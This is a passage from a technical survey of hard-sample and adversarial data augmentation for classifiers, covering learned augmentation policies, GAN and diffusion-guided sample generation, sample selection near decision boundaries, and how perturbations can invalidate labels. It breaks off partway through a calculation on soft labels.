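*Adversarial AutoAugment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to large-scale image classification. Its policy network chooses from 16 operations, such as rotation, shearing and changes of contrast, each at 10 strengths. A policy consists of five pairs of operations, and each image receives one pair at random. In each pass through the training set, the policy network draws eight policies. The classifier trains on eight copies of each batch, one per policy, and the program records the average loss $\mathcal{L}_m$ under each policy $m$.

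Most of these operations are not differentiable in their settings, so the method uses REINFORCE, a standard algorithm from reinforcement learning. It changes the policy network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \tilde{\mathcal{L}}_m \,\nabla_\theta \log p_m$$

where $p_m$ is the probability of drawing policy $m$, $M$ is 8, and $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_m$ is the loss after normalising across the eight policies. Policies that gave a high loss become more probable. The policy network doesn't take the image as input, so it learns what is hard for the classifier in general and not what is hard for a particular photograph.

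On CIFAR-10, the best network had an error of 1.36%, against 1.48% with AutoAugment. The ImageNet ablation says more about the cause. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in four ways:

| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| Standard augmentation, one copy of each image | 23.69% |
| Standard augmentation, eight copies | 22.70% |
| Random policies, eight copies | 21.68% |
| Learned policies, eight copies | 20.60% |

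About a third of the gain came from using eight copies and changing the learning-rate schedule. Another third came from random variety, and the last third, 1.08 points, came from learning the policies. The spread between runs was only 0.15 points, so the gain from learning the policies is real. Using eight copies takes about eight times as much computation in training, and it also makes the method look better than it should in comparisons with methods that use one copy.

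It is less certain that hardness explains that last step. Blaas and colleagues tested this method directly in their experiment where the hardest alteration lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy, replacing the policy network with an exhaustive search that solves the same maximisation properly. The search chose the top two of ten strengths 77% of the time, while the policy network of Zhang and colleagues did so less than 30% of the time. The policy network also kept choosing the operations almost uniformly. It therefore seems to have worked partly because it maximised the loss badly. Blaas and colleagues suspect that its benefit came from randomness and a mild increase in difficulty during training.

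They tried to reproduce that benefit with explicit schedules that mix easy and hard alterations, using two copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, the best schedule gained 0.9 points, compared with 0.8 for random alterations. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it gained only 1.2 points, compared with 1.8 for random alterations. They ran no ImageNet experiments and never used eight copies, so they did not overturn Zhang and colleagues' figure of 1.08 points, which has no agreed explanation.

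### Learned alterations for adversarial training

Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023), in *AROID*, train a policy network to prepare images for adversarial training on pixel changes. Unlike the policy network in Adversarial AutoAugment, theirs looks at each image and chooses a flip, a crop, a colour or shape change and an erasure for it. The reward is

$$\big[\text{loss under attack} - \text{loss without attack}\big] - \lambda\,\big[\text{rise in a reference network's loss}\big]$$

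The first bracket is large when the alteration leaves the image easy to attack. The reference network was trained only on unaltered images, so the second bracket penalises alterations that move the image far from ordinary data. A further penalty stops any alteration from becoming too probable or too rare.

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, AROID raised a wide ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.26% with random flips and crops to 55.91%, and its clean accuracy from 85.83% to 88.99%. An earlier scheme that treats all images alike, rather than using a policy for each one, achieved most of that gain, reaching 55.29% and 88.61%. However, tuning that scheme on a smaller network took 412 GPU-hours, compared with 9 for AROID.

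Li and colleagues also trained a new classifier using a policy network that had been trained alongside a different classifier. Robust accuracy was 55.61%, only 0.3 points lower than when the policy network and classifier were trained together. Adapting the alterations to the classifier's exact weaknesses therefore mattered little, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that samples work because they lie near that classifier's own boundary.

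### AugMax: random operations, hard mixtures

*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) builds on AugMix, which passes an image through three random chains of standard operations, averages the three results with random weights, and blends the average with the original. AugMax keeps the random chains but uses gradient ascent to find the weights that give the highest loss. It has no generator and searches for each image separately. The search is short because it covers four numbers, takes at most ten steps, and uses the early stopping of friendly adversarial training, which ends it soon after the first wrong prediction. On ImageNet, an epoch took about one and a half times as long as with AugMix.

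The main test was CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 common corruptions. The largest of three networks reached 92.11%, against 89.08% with AugMix. That comparison includes a second change, a new normalisation layer that rescales the features of original and altered images separately. On a smaller network, Wang and colleagues separated the two:

| Training images | Ordinary normalisation | New normalisation |
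|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 89.01% | 89.74% |
| AugMax | not tested | 90.67% |

With the same layer, the hard mixtures improved robustness to corruptions by 0.93 points, a little over half of the total improvement. The runs varied by 0.16 to 0.35 points. Both methods use the same operations, so this is one of the cleaner measurements of the effect of hardness. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. On the corrupted version of ImageNet, the full method gained only 0.43 points, and it lost 0.44 points of accuracy on clean images.

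Spatial robustness improved more. Under a worst-of-10 attack with rotations and shifts, the largest CIFAR-10 network kept 63.20% accuracy, compared with 54.30% for AugMix and 30.30% for ordinary training. The AugMix network lacked the new normalisation in this test, so the hard transformations may not explain all of the nine-point gain over AugMix.

AugMax did worse when it searched over more than the mixing weights. On CIFAR-100-C, a ResNet-18 scored 62.67% with AugMix and 64.02% with AugMax. When the search also set the strengths of the operations, such as rotation angles, the score fell to 38.65%, ten points below a network with only standard augmentation. Searching over the strengths and leaving the mixing weights random gave 56.89%. The mixing weights are safer to optimise, probably because a blend of three mild alterations stays fairly mild whatever the weights are.

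### Generators guided by a teacher

In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of an already trained "teacher". Nix, Burg and Sinz (2023), in *HARD*, train an augmenter to find images on which the two disagree. It maximises

$$\lambda_s\, D\big[f_s(x'), f_t(x')\big] - \lambda_t\, D\big[f_t(x'), f_t(x)\big]$$

where $f_s$ and $f_t$ are the outputs of student and teacher and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. The first part rewards disagreement. The second requires the teacher's answer to stay the same as for the original image, so the teacher does the job of Mounsaveng and colleagues' class discriminator. Such a sample need not lie near anyone's decision boundary. It lies where the student has not yet learned to ignore a change that the teacher ignores.

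In these distillation experiments, the largest gain came from an augmenter that outputs affine transforms. The teacher was a ResNet-18 and the student was a vision transformer, which has no built-in tolerance for shifts. Distillation with random rotations, crops and flips gave 80.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the augmenter raised this to 87.8%. With a ResNet-18 as the student and a larger teacher, the same augmenter raised accuracy only from 93.3% to 93.5%. On ImageNet, the best augmenters gained 0.9 points for a ResNet-18 and 0.5 for a vision transformer over a baseline with strong augmentation. Results on corrupted or stylised images were mixed.

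Nix and colleagues did not distil a student on random affine transforms of similar strength, so the 6.9-point difference does not separate the effect of variety from that of hardness. They came closer to this test on MNIST, where a student trained on random affine transforms without a teacher classified 90.4% of shifted digits correctly, compared with 84.1% for a student distilled with the learned transforms. On centred digits, the distilled student did better, with 99.2% compared with 95.4%.

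*TeachAugment* (Suzuki, 2022) uses a teacher for ordinary classification. Two small networks output affine transforms and colour changes that raise the classifier's loss and keep the teacher's loss low. The teacher is a running average of the classifier's own past weights, so it needs no separate training. Suzuki then changed only the objective. On CIFAR-10, maximising the loss without the teacher again did worse than standard augmentation, with an error of 3.6% compared with 3.1%, while using the teacher reduced the error to 2.5%.

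The form of the hardness term also mattered. Suzuki uses $-\log(1-p_y)$, as do Mounsaveng and colleagues. On CIFAR-100 this term gave an error of 17.4%, compared with 18.4% for standard augmentation and 18.7% for maximising the ordinary cross-entropy. Suzuki's explanation is that the cross-entropy has almost no gradient on images that the classifier gets right with confidence, which are the ones most in need of change.

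### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly recombine these parts. *The Power of Many* (2025) trains a generator for adversarial training that outputs a complete pixel change in one forward pass, within an $\ell_\infty$ limit, instead of using PGD's repeated steps. This fully amortises the search, but the method returns to maximising the loss and relies only on the limit to keep the label correct.

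*A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) deals with images whose owners have added faint noise so that networks cannot learn from them. The method learns a combination of up to 18 standard alterations that raises a stand-in classifier's loss, while penalizing changes to the pixels and to the image's perceived content. The paper includes the control that Saberi and Faghih left out, a random search over the same alterations with the same stand-in classifier and training procedure. The gradient search found more effective alterations than the random search. This result may not carry over to ordinary training sets, which have no protective noise to destroy.

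*Learning-State-Aware Dynamic Generative Data Augmentation on Small-Scale Datasets* (2026) sets the strength of each image's alteration from the image's current loss and how fast that loss has been falling, rather than maximising the loss. It applies the alteration to the part of the image showing the object and uses a diffusion model to generate a new background.

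## Generative models that produce samples near the boundary

Almost all the samples discussed so far are altered real images. A generative model can instead produce new images from random noise, which might cover parts of the boundary that no altered training image would reach. Because the model has learned what images of each class look like, its samples should stay realistic. But an ordinary generator is trained without information about where a particular classifier's boundary lies. An engineer can use this information while training the generator, at each step of generating an image, or afterwards to choose among finished images.

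### A GAN with a penalty on confident predictions

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN*, brought the classifier into the generator's training. Their starting point is a conditional GAN, whose generator receives a class label as well as random noise. The discriminator estimates both whether an image is real and which class it shows, so the generator learns to produce realistic images of the requested class. To its usual loss $L_G$, Sun and colleagues add a penalty computed with a frozen, already trained classifier:

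$$L = L_G + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U,\, p(x'))\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U, p) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

Here $p(x')$ is the classifier's predicted distribution over the $K$ classes for the generated image $x'$, $U$ is the uniform distribution over those classes, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is zero only when all $K$ classes are equally probable. With two classes, this happens exactly on the decision boundary. In a demonstration with two clusters of points in a plane, the generated points gathered along the boundary, and changing $\beta$ changed how close they were to it.

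With ten classes, the penalty can favour a confidently classified image over one on the boundary, because it mainly discourages very small probabilities. An image with a probability of 0.49 for cat, 0.49 for dog and 0.0025 for each of the other eight classes lies exactly on the boundary and has a penalty of 2.63. An image with 0.91 for cat and 0.01 for each other class is far from the boundary but has a lower penalty, 1.85. The mixed-target loss of Saberi and Faghih avoids this problem because it rewards only the true class and the nearest wrong one. Sun and colleagues report no logit margins for their generated images, so it is unclear how many of them lay near a boundary.

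Once the GAN is trained, they continue training the classifier on real images and GAN images, using the class requested from the GAN as each generated image's label. They include the real images to protect accuracy, since the GAN sometimes produces an image that does not match its label. Clean accuracy still fell on all three datasets, from 99.2% to 97.7% on MNIST, from 90.9% to 85.4% on Fashion-MNIST and from 81.7% to 80.9% on CIFAR-10.

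The table shows the reported robustness on CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change that causes an error. Defensive distillation is an older defence that trains a network on softened class probabilities.

| Training | Clean | Fast gradient sign method, limit 0.03 | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7% | 23.0% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 76.2% | 54.3% | 38.9% | 34.4% |
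| Defensive distillation | 84.9% | 75.5% | 75.1% | 0.0% |
| Boundary Conditional GAN | 80.9% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.7% |

These results are too good to be credible. PGD lowered the network's accuracy by less than one percentage point, while even the strongest CIFAR-10 networks of later years lose far more under AutoAttack. The 80.7% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack is even harder to believe. As Sun and colleagues write it, that attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so an effective search could eventually cause an error on almost any image. The high accuracy therefore suggests that the search failed.

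One likely reason is that the extra training made the classifier's gradients uninformative. Defensive distillation shows a similar pattern in the table, with 75.1% accuracy under PGD and 0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Ding and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained only on boundary copies. Sun and colleagues do not state the limit they used for PGD, and they did not try any attack that works without gradients. They also did not test a conditional GAN without the penalty, so even a real gain in robustness could have come from the additional images.

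### How to steer a diffusion model

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for generating images, and they also supplied the synthetic data for the most robust CIFAR-10 networks. As Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, explain, training begins by adding random noise to real images in many small steps. After $t$ steps, the noisy image is

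$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the real image, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise from the noisy image, usually with a class label or a text description as a further input. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network predicts. Many models do all this on a compressed version of the image and decode the result at the end.

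The predicted noise also gives the score, which is the direction in which the noisy image most quickly becomes more probable:

$$s(x_t) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) \approx -\frac{\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

In this literature, "score" means this gradient, not a class's logit. An engineer can steer the process by adding another direction to the score at every step, such as one that makes a classifier less certain. The generator needs no further training, so it can be used with many classifiers, whereas Sun and colleagues' GAN needs new training for each one.

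### ScoreMix: following two classes at once

Rahimi and Marcel (2026), in *ScoreMix*, generate images that lie between two classes. At every step, the diffusion model computes the score of the same noisy image once for class A and once for class B. The program then follows a weighted average:

$$s_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,s_A + \lambda\,s_B$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value they use, this is the gradient of the average of $\log p_A$ and $\log p_B$. That average is high only where the image is fairly probable for both classes. Mixup blends the pixels of two finished faces and produces a double exposure, while this method tends to produce one coherent face that resembles both people. The weights add up to 1 so that the mixed score stays roughly the same size as scores in training. Much larger weights can make the image unrealistic.

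They tested the method on face recognition, with a training set of 160,000 photographs of 10,000 people. They trained the generator on the same photographs, so the generated images added no outside data. They generated 20 faces for each of 10,000 pairs of people and treated each pair as a new person, so no face that was half one person and half the other was labelled as either. The network therefore learned to recognise 20,000 people.

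The formula doesn't include a classifier, so an image halfway between two people for the generator may not be halfway between them for the recognition network. To check, Rahimi and Marcel measured cosine distances using features from a network trained only on the real faces. Cosine distance is 0 for features that point in the same direction and 1 for features at right angles. On average, the mixed faces were 0.687 from the centres of their two source classes and 0.775 from the 100 nearest other classes.

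This shows that the faces resemble their sources more than they resemble most other people, but not that they lie on the boundary. A face at distances of 0.40 and 0.97 from its two sources would have almost the same average, and the network would easily assign it to the closer one. The distance to other people is also an average over 100 classes, so one of those classes could be closer than either source. The logit margin would have settled both points. The measurements make it less likely that the faces were hard to classify simply because they were badly generated, since faces from the same pair varied about as much as photographs of one real person.

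As a control, Rahimi and Marcel had the generator produce unmixed faces of the 10,000 real people. The table gives the share of true matches the network accepted on the IJB-C benchmark when the threshold allowed one false match in a million. It also gives the average of the five scores they report.

| Images added | IJB-C | Average of five scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 64.2% |
| Unmixed faces, labelled as new people | 72.8% | 65.5% |
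| Unmixed faces, original labels | 76.2% | 67.4% |
| ScoreMix faces | 77.1% | 68.5% |

Unmixed faces with their original labels achieved about three quarters of ScoreMix's average gain, and mixing accounts for the remaining gain of about one point. Mixing looks much more valuable when the unmixed faces are labeled as new people, but that comparison weakens the control because the network has to tell a person apart from a copy of the same person. ScoreMix's individual scores varied by 0.3 to 1.4 points across repeated runs.

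The results for different pairs go against the idea of aiming at the nearest wrong class. Mixing the people whose class centres were closest raised a slightly different average from 63.8% to 64.9%, while mixing the most distant people raised it to 67.4%. Rahimi and Marcel suggest that the generator cannot reproduce the subtle differences between similar people, so mixing them teaches the network little. A generator may therefore be least useful at the boundaries between similar classes, where a classifier most needs help.

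On ImageNet, the classifiers kept the original 1,000 classes, and each mixture had a label divided between its two sources. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 44.5% for a ResNet-50 and from 45.1% to 46.0% for another network. These networks trained briefly on small images, and a ResNet-50 normally exceeds 75%, so it is unclear whether the gain would persist with full training. On CUB-200, a small dataset of bird species, training with mixtures lowered accuracy from 25.8% to 23.0%. The generator had too few photographs to learn from and often produced poor images of birds.

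The method also requires a lot of computation. Training the face generator took 42 hours on a data-centre GPU, and sampling from it took 14 hours on a single consumer GPU. By comparison, training the recognition network on only the real photographs took two and a half hours on four consumer GPUs.

### RiskyDiff: guiding generation toward errors

*Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, by Yu, Zou and colleagues, introduces RiskyDiff, which uses the classifier's gradient. RiskyDiff builds on a diffusion model that takes two inputs, a text embedding of the class name and an image embedding. Both embeddings are lists of numbers from CLIP, a network that places pictures and descriptions with similar meanings close together.

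The method first looks for the embedding of an image that the classifier is likely to misclassify. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the CLIP embeddings of each class's validation images and trains a small network to predict the classifier's errors from these embeddings. It then draws embeddings from the distribution until the network predicts an error.

The second part acts during generation. At each step, the program estimates what the finished image $\hat x$ will look like and computes

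$$S = -\log p_y(\hat x) + \lambda\, h(\hat x)\cdot c_y$$

The first term is the classifier's loss for the intended class $y$. The second measures how well the CLIP embedding $h(\hat x)$ matches the text embedding $c_y$ of the class name, and is there to preserve the label. The program then changes the predicted noise to

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta - g\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{\nabla S}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert}$$

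which adds a push of length $g$ to the score, in the direction that raises $S$ fastest. Yu and colleagues set $g$ to 10 on most datasets and $\lambda$ to 0.0001. With such a small $\lambda$, the text and image embeddings given to the generator probably do more to preserve the class than the second term does.

The method maximises the loss, so it pushes samples towards errors rather than towards the boundary. It also divides the gradient by its length, which keeps the push equally strong after a sample crosses the boundary. Without this division, guidance based on the mixed-target loss would shrink to zero as the two classes approached equal probability.

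A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet misclassified 71.5% of the images that RiskyDiff generated for it, compared with 65.1% for AdvDiffuser and 12.5% for AdvDiff, two earlier methods. A misclassified image that was meant to show a cat counts toward these rates whether it shows a hard-to-recognize cat or no longer shows a cat. Three other networks that played no part in generating the RiskyDiff images misclassified 39% to 43% of them.

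Retraining on the images is a better test of their value. Yu and colleagues added 12,000 of them to the CIFAR-100 training set and compared the result with that of adding 12,000 images generated by the same diffusion model without guidance.

| Network | Original data | Unguided images added | RiskyDiff images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 79.1% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 79.4% | 79.7% |
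| WideResNet | 78.9% | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| GoogleNet | 77.0% | 77.2% | 77.7% |

On average, unguided images raised accuracy by 0.5 points and RiskyDiff images raised it by about 1.05, so about half of the gain came from guidance. For DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, RiskyDiff's 0.3-point advantage over unguided images is about the size of the spread between runs.

The gains were much larger on pictures in an unfamiliar style. On PACS, Yu and colleagues trained networks on paintings and tested them on photographs, cartoons and sketches. All four networks scored 4.2 to 7.0 points higher with RiskyDiff images than with unguided ones, the strongest result for steered generation in this group of methods. A ResNet-50 scored 77.7% with the original data, 74.4% with unguided images and 81.4% with RiskyDiff images.

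The cause of RiskyDiff's accuracy gains is less certain, because the retraining experiments did not test the two parts of the method separately. Besides pushing samples toward errors, RiskyDiff uses labelled validation images to choose its embeddings, which may by itself make the samples more relevant and varied. Hardness alone was clearly not enough, since images from AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff often left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Yu and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels, and show AdvDiffuser images labelled as cats that look more like tigers.

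### Deliberate Practice: generating uncertain samples during training

A fixed set of generated images can become less useful as the classifier learns. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) observe that each further batch of synthetic data tends to help less than the one before. Their method, Deliberate Practice, generates informative samples directly, whereas the usual approach is to generate a large set and discard the uninformative part. It generates new samples repeatedly during training to target the classifier's current weaknesses.

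The method measures how informative a sample is by the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, which is low for a confident prediction and high for an uncertain one. Guiding a diffusion model by entropy means adding its gradient to the score:

$$\tilde s = s + \omega\,\nabla_{x_t} H\big(p(\hat x)\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $\omega$ sets the strength. Like RiskyDiff, this uses an estimate of the finished image. Unlike RiskyDiff's loss, entropy does not keep rising as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong class.

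Entropy is also a better guide to the boundary than Sun and colleagues' penalty, but it is imperfect. It correctly ranks the image with 0.49 each for cat and dog (entropy 0.82) above the confident cat (0.50). But an image with 0.5 for cat and the other half spread evenly over nine other classes has an entropy of 1.79, despite a logit margin of 2.2. With many classes, strong guidance therefore leads toward images with probability spread over many classes rather than a tie between two.

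Askari-Hemmat and colleagues argue theoretically that training on challenging examples makes accuracy improve faster as the dataset grows. In their experiments, the method needed significantly fewer samples and training steps than adding synthetic data that wasn't guided toward such examples. This efficiency is a separate benefit from higher final accuracy, and may matter more when generating images takes a lot of compute.

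### LiBaGS: choosing among finished images

Selection leaves the generator alone and decides which of its images to keep. LiBaGS, the method of Moturu and colleagues, first trains a scoring classifier on the real data. For each candidate image, it takes the difference $\Delta$ between the two highest class probabilities and computes a boundary weight

$$a = \exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

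which is 1 on the boundary and falls off at a rate set by $\tau$. It multiplies this by the entropy $u$ and by a realism weight $b$ between 0 and 1, which is high for candidates whose features lie close to those of real images. The product $r = a\,u\,b$ measures how useful the candidate might be.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.9. A candidate with probabilities of 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog has $a = 0.88$ and $u = 0.69$, so $r$ is about 0.55. If the probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.1, $r$ drops to about 0.0001. With only two classes, $a$ and $u$ both depend only on $\Delta$, so the product counts closeness to the boundary twice.

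The method then subtracts the amount of real data nearby:

$$G = \max\left(0,\; \sqrt{\frac{r}{\lambda}} - n\,\hat p\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of real images, $\hat p$ is their estimated density around the candidate, and $\lambda$ is a constant that fixes the total number of samples. If the square root is 3, a candidate in a region with a density term of 1 scores 2, and one in a region with a density term of 4 scores zero. Moturu and colleagues derive this rule by assuming that the error in a region is inversely proportional to the number of samples there.

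Under the same assumption, the first synthetic sample in a region that already has the equivalent of one real sample reduces the estimated error by $r/2$, the second by $r/6$ and the third by $r/12$. LiBaGS stops when the largest remaining reduction falls below a threshold. It also avoids near-duplicates by favouring selections that represent many good candidates.

Moturu and colleagues tested LiBaGS on three two-class tasks, each with five random seeds. Every selection rule they compared it with chose the same number of candidates. The entropy rule uses the criterion from Deliberate Practice but does not generate new images during training.

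| Training data | Two crescents | Digits 3 and 8 | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 88.59% | 93.91% | 80.40% ± 2.30 |
| Plus random candidates | 92.99% | 94.91% | 81.20% ± 1.59 |
| Plus most uncertain candidates | 94.31% | 93.91% | 80.84% ± 1.99 |
| Plus highest-entropy candidates | 94.37% | 94.66% | 81.01% ± 1.40 |
| Plus LiBaGS selection | 94.54% | 95.40% | 81.59% ± 1.67 |

On cats and dogs, LiBaGS beats random selection by 0.39 points, or about six of the 1,600 test images. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about one point. Even the 1.19-point gain over real data alone is smaller than its standard error of about 1.3. Comparing the methods seed by seed might give a more precise estimate, but these averages do not establish that the selection helped.

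These results give even less support to selecting samples because they are near the boundary. Choosing the most uncertain candidates did worse than choosing at random on both image tasks, and on the digits it did no better than adding no samples. With two classes, entropy and uncertainty rank candidates in the same order if both are computed from the same classifier's probabilities. Yet the results for the two rules differ by 0.75 points on the digits, which suggests how much the results vary for reasons unrelated to the boundary.

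Closeness to the boundary clearly helped only on the crescents, where the training data had a gap near the boundary. If LiBaGS has an advantage on images, it comes from combining closeness with realism and density.

The cat and dog set-up also makes it hard to detect a difference between selections of candidates. Stable Diffusion produced only 50 candidates per class, so two selections could share many images. The candidates appear to be altered versions of another 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per class. If so, random candidates also added information that the 25 real training images lacked. The digit candidates included real digits that the researchers had held back.

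### Soft labels near the boundary

A generator asked for a cat may produce something that could equally be a dog. LiBaGS therefore gives each selected image a soft label, which divides the weight between classes:

$$\tilde y = (1-a)\,e_c + a\,\pi$$

Here $e_c$ puts all the weight on the class requested from the generator, and $\pi$ is the scoring classifier's probabilities. Far from the boundary, $a$ is small, so the label puts most of its weight on the requested class. The candidate with 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog has an $a$ of 0.88, so if it was requested as a cat, its label is 0.60 cat and 0.40 dog.

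Soft labels limit the damage from a wrong label but also weaken the main reason for using boundary samples. If the classifier in training gives the same probabilities as the scoring classifier, the gradient with respect to the logits (predicted probabilities minus label) is

$$\pi - \tilde y = (1-a)\,(\pi - e_c)$$

which is 12% of the gradient with an ordinary label in the example, and zero exactly on the boundary. The final classifier starts from new weights, so it can still learn from these images. But what it learns close to the boundary is mostly the scoring classifier's existing opinion, which rests on a few dozen real images.

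An experiment with text shows that soft labels can be necessary. In *Enhancing Effectiveness and Robustness in a Low-Resource Regime*, Jin, Lee and colleagues (2024) encode a sentence as a list of numbers, move it by gradient steps toward equal probabilities for all classes, and decode the result into a new sentence. They use the classifier's probabilities for the new sentence as its soft label. With 1% of a film-review dataset, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 88.9% with soft labels, and to 87.2% when the new sentences kept their original labels. On a task with six types of question, accuracy was 67.0% without augmentation and 68.2% with soft labels, but only 51.3% with the original labels. Some sentences had plainly changed meaning, such as a positive review in which "you are in for a treat" became "you are in for hatred". When an attack swapped words in sentences from a third dataset, accuracy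 was 36%, compared with 22% after training on simple word edits. Jin and colleagues did not compare their sentences with ones decoded without the gradient steps, so their results do not isolate the effect of moving toward the boundary.

### When generated images are too easy

Without steering, generators may produce images that are easier than real ones. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (Zhang, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) examined this with photographs of simulated injuries, collected to train rescue robots. The 362 photographs showed 211 subjects, who were either mannequins or actors in make-up. The tasks were to recognise severe bleeding and injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs. The researchers compared seven image generation methods against AugMix, which only combines standard alterations, and expanded each training set to 2,000 images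 per class.

No generator beat AugMix consistently. A ResNet-50 was trained on each expanded set and scored by macro-recall, the share of images recognised correctly in each class, averaged over the classes. Images from OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 lowered macro-recall on four of the five tasks, by 8 to 27 points. The most reliable generator, which learned from the dataset and then altered real photographs, raised macro-recall by 1 to 9 points on four tasks and lowered it by 0.9 on the fifth. Another raised it by 32.6 points for head injuries but lowered it on two other tasks. Such swings are not surprising with only about 63 subjects available for testing, so the experiment is better evidence that the results are unpredictable than that generated images never help.

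To measure how hard generated images were to classify, Zhang and colleagues picked about 50 good images from each of five generators and gave them to classifiers trained on real photographs with AugMix. Recall was 11% to 45% higher on the generated images than on comparable real ones. The generators tended to produce textbook injuries, in good light and without dirt over the wound. Picking images by hand for visual quality and a clear label probably exaggerated the difference, because ambiguous images were less likely to be chosen.

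The generator of Mounsaveng and colleagues showed a similar tendency, turning clothes into simpler templates. A generator learns what is typical of a class, and images near the boundary are often atypical. None of the generators in the injury study received any signal from a classifier, so the study's results are not evidence against RiskyDiff or Deliberate Practice. But they suggest that those methods have to overcome a bias toward easy images, using a generator whose training data may have contained no valid hard ones.

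Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with more data, using photographs of welds and starting from 500 real images per class. AugMix still achieved a higher macro-recall (80.5%) than any of the five generators they tried (75.4% to 77.8%).

They also added the hand-picked injury images to the real ones and applied AugMix to the combined set. Three of the five generators then beat AugMix alone by 18 to 24 points on arm injuries, but all five did worse than AugMix alone on leg injuries, by 4 to 16 points. The most successful generator, which made small changes to real photographs, improved results on four of the five tasks. Without AugMix, classifiers trained on the combined set tended to predict the most common class for every image.

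## Keeping the label correct and choosing how hard samples should be

A hard sample keeps the label of the original image, although the alteration can change what the image shows. For example, a smooth warp that bends the two upper strokes of an open-topped handwritten 4 toward each other makes it harder to classify, and once the strokes meet, people read it as a 9. The classifier's boundary may lie before or after that point. If it lies after, a search that stops exactly on the boundary produces a 9 labelled as a 4.

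### Images that change class while the prediction stays the same

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) produced such images deliberately. For each MNIST digit, their program looked for the most similar training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the digit to look more like that image, within a limit. In one version it copied over only some of the differing strokes, which could turn an 8 into a 3. The search did not use a classifier. Forty people labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits, and a digit counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class.

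| Alteration (pixel values run from 0 to 1) | Digits that changed class |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A small number of pixels, by any amount | 55% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4, edited by hand | 88% |

The successful changes that were limited to a few pixels altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. On these digits, an ordinary ResNet-18's predictions matched the new human label 80% of the time. The predictions of five networks built or trained to resist pixel changes matched it only 27% to 58% of the time, because these networks tended to keep predicting the old class.

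Another network was proven to predict the correct original class for 87% of the test digits after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Some changes within that limit turn the digit into something else, so the proof, though correct, guarantees a label that no longer applies. On the hundred digits altered automatically within the limit, the network predicted the original class 96% of the time, but its predictions matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the fifty digits edited by hand, they matched 12% of the time.

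Changes of 0.3 or 0.4 are about ten times the usual limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem at this smaller limit. The paper's best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, or 7% of the whole test set, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Some of the photographs were hard to recognise to begin with, since people also made mistakes on the unaltered versions, though their accuracy on those was about 25 percentage points higher.

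Attacks used during training can have this effect too. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked like either a horse or a dog after their ten-step training attack, but they did not count how often this happens. They also note that images made by attacking ordinary networks have misled only people who had little time to look. The risk of wrong labels therefore seems to grow as a network becomes more robust, because an attack has to change the image more visibly to fool it.

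### Hard and soft labels at an ambiguous point

A simple calculation shows when an inherited label corrects the classifier and when it does damage. Let $x$ be the amount of warping applied to the 4, with zero at the point where half of people read a 4 and half a 9. Negative values look more like a 4. Suppose the classifier's logit margin for 4 over 9 is

$$m = 2(b - x)$$

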